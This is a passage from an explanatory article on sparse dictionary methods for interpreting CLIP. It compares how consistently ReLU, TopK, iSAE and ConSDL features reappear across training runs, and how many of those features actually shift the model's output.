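| Nested dictionaries of increasing size | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| iSAE, a TopK variant designed for consistency | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| ConSDL, the new method | 0.78 | 0.74 |

With thousands of candidates, some will be slightly similar by chance, so the baseline for similarity is above zero. In artificial data with known features, a TopK dictionary that had almost completely failed to find them still scored 0.18. That test used randomly spread directions, so the baseline for CLIP could be different, but the result makes the score of 0.27 look very low.

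The averages combine features that recur across training runs with features that don't. About a third of the ReLU features (4,000 of 12,288) had an average similarity above 0.7 to their partners in the other two runs. In Choi and colleagues' examples of inconsistent TopK features, the supposed partners respond to unrelated images. A feature published from a single run could therefore be missing from the next one, even if the images that activate it have a clear theme.

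ConSDL raised the number of recurring features to about 9,000. An ordinary dictionary computes all the feature strengths in one pass through its encoder, which is fast but inexact. ConSDL replaces the encoder with a search, run for each activation, for the strengths that best balance reconstruction and sparsity. It then corrects the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty. It also discourages features that are active together from having nearly the same direction. Training takes about 12 times as long as for a ReLU dictionary, and analysing a new token takes nearly 60 times as long.

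The last part of the method matters because duplicates can inflate agreement. In a version of ConSDL without it, more than 5,500 features had near-copies and the similarity was 0.85, higher than for the full method. Removing the duplicates lowered the similarity to 0.78. ReLU dictionaries often contain duplicates too, so their 4,000 recurring features may represent fewer than 4,000 different concepts.

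A feature that doesn't reappear after retraining may still reflect information in the encoder, because two dictionaries can divide the same information differently. One run might have features for dog breeds and the next for coat colours, and both sets could fit the same activations, much as one code in the toy example used "apple" and the other used "red" and "round". One-to-one pairing also records a partial failure when one broad feature in the first run splits into three narrow ones in the second.

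Reappearing after retraining also doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the encoder. All three runs used ImageNet and the same sparsity rule, so a feature could reappear because of either one. For example, ImageNet's many dog images could produce the same feature every time. In artificial data, Choi and colleagues found that agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true directions (0.90) and the true strengths (0.99). But they built that data as sparse sums of directions, as the method assumes, and they acknowledge that agreement alone doesn't establish recovery.

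A ReLU dictionary, for example, has one feature for beer bottles and other beer-related things, while ConSDL has separate features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A small ConSDL dictionary has one feature for golden retrievers that corresponds to six in a larger one, covering fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. In ReLU and TopK dictionaries, the retriever feature stays almost unchanged as the dictionary grows. CLIP evidently contains information about retrievers at both levels of detail, and retraining dictionaries can't establish which level is CLIP's own.

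More consistent features are not always more useful. Choi and colleagues tested how well a single feature could identify a class in six image datasets, with a maximum score of 1. For CLIP, ConSDL scored 0.52 and ReLU 0.48, but the fairly consistent iSAE scored only 0.24. For DINOv2, ReLU scored 0.45 and ConSDL 0.44.

Fel and colleagues' *Archetypal SAE* is another attempt to make the same features reappear after retraining, by keeping their directions close to real activations. Choi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they couldn't get stable results with it in their settings, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better. Until someone tests both under the same conditions, the safest practice is to train at least two dictionaries and publish example features that appear in both.

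### Features that change the output

A feature that returns in every run may still have no effect on what CLIP does. In their work on steering CLIP, Joseph and colleagues changed the strength of 12,000 sampled features, one at a time, and found that 1,322 (11%) clearly shifted the model's output. The rate for CLIP's individual neurons was similar, at roughly 10% to 15%. But the dictionary has many more features than the model has neurons, so it offers thousands more ways to steer the output.

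The other 89% may still matter. Some could have an effect only in combination, as when Lim and colleagues had to remove a second set of features before a description changed from sitting to standing. Others could describe local details that are of little use in CLIP's caption training. A feature for a warbler's black necklace might barely change the output for most photographs, yet determine a bird classifier's answer. The low figure is a reason not to assume that CLIP relies on every feature in a gallery, but it doesn't show that the remaining features are false.

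The 11% still need names, because a shift in the output doesn't show which visual property caused it. The pictures that Gu and colleagues reconstructed can help identify that property, although they improved a language model's predictions much less than weakly activating photographs did.
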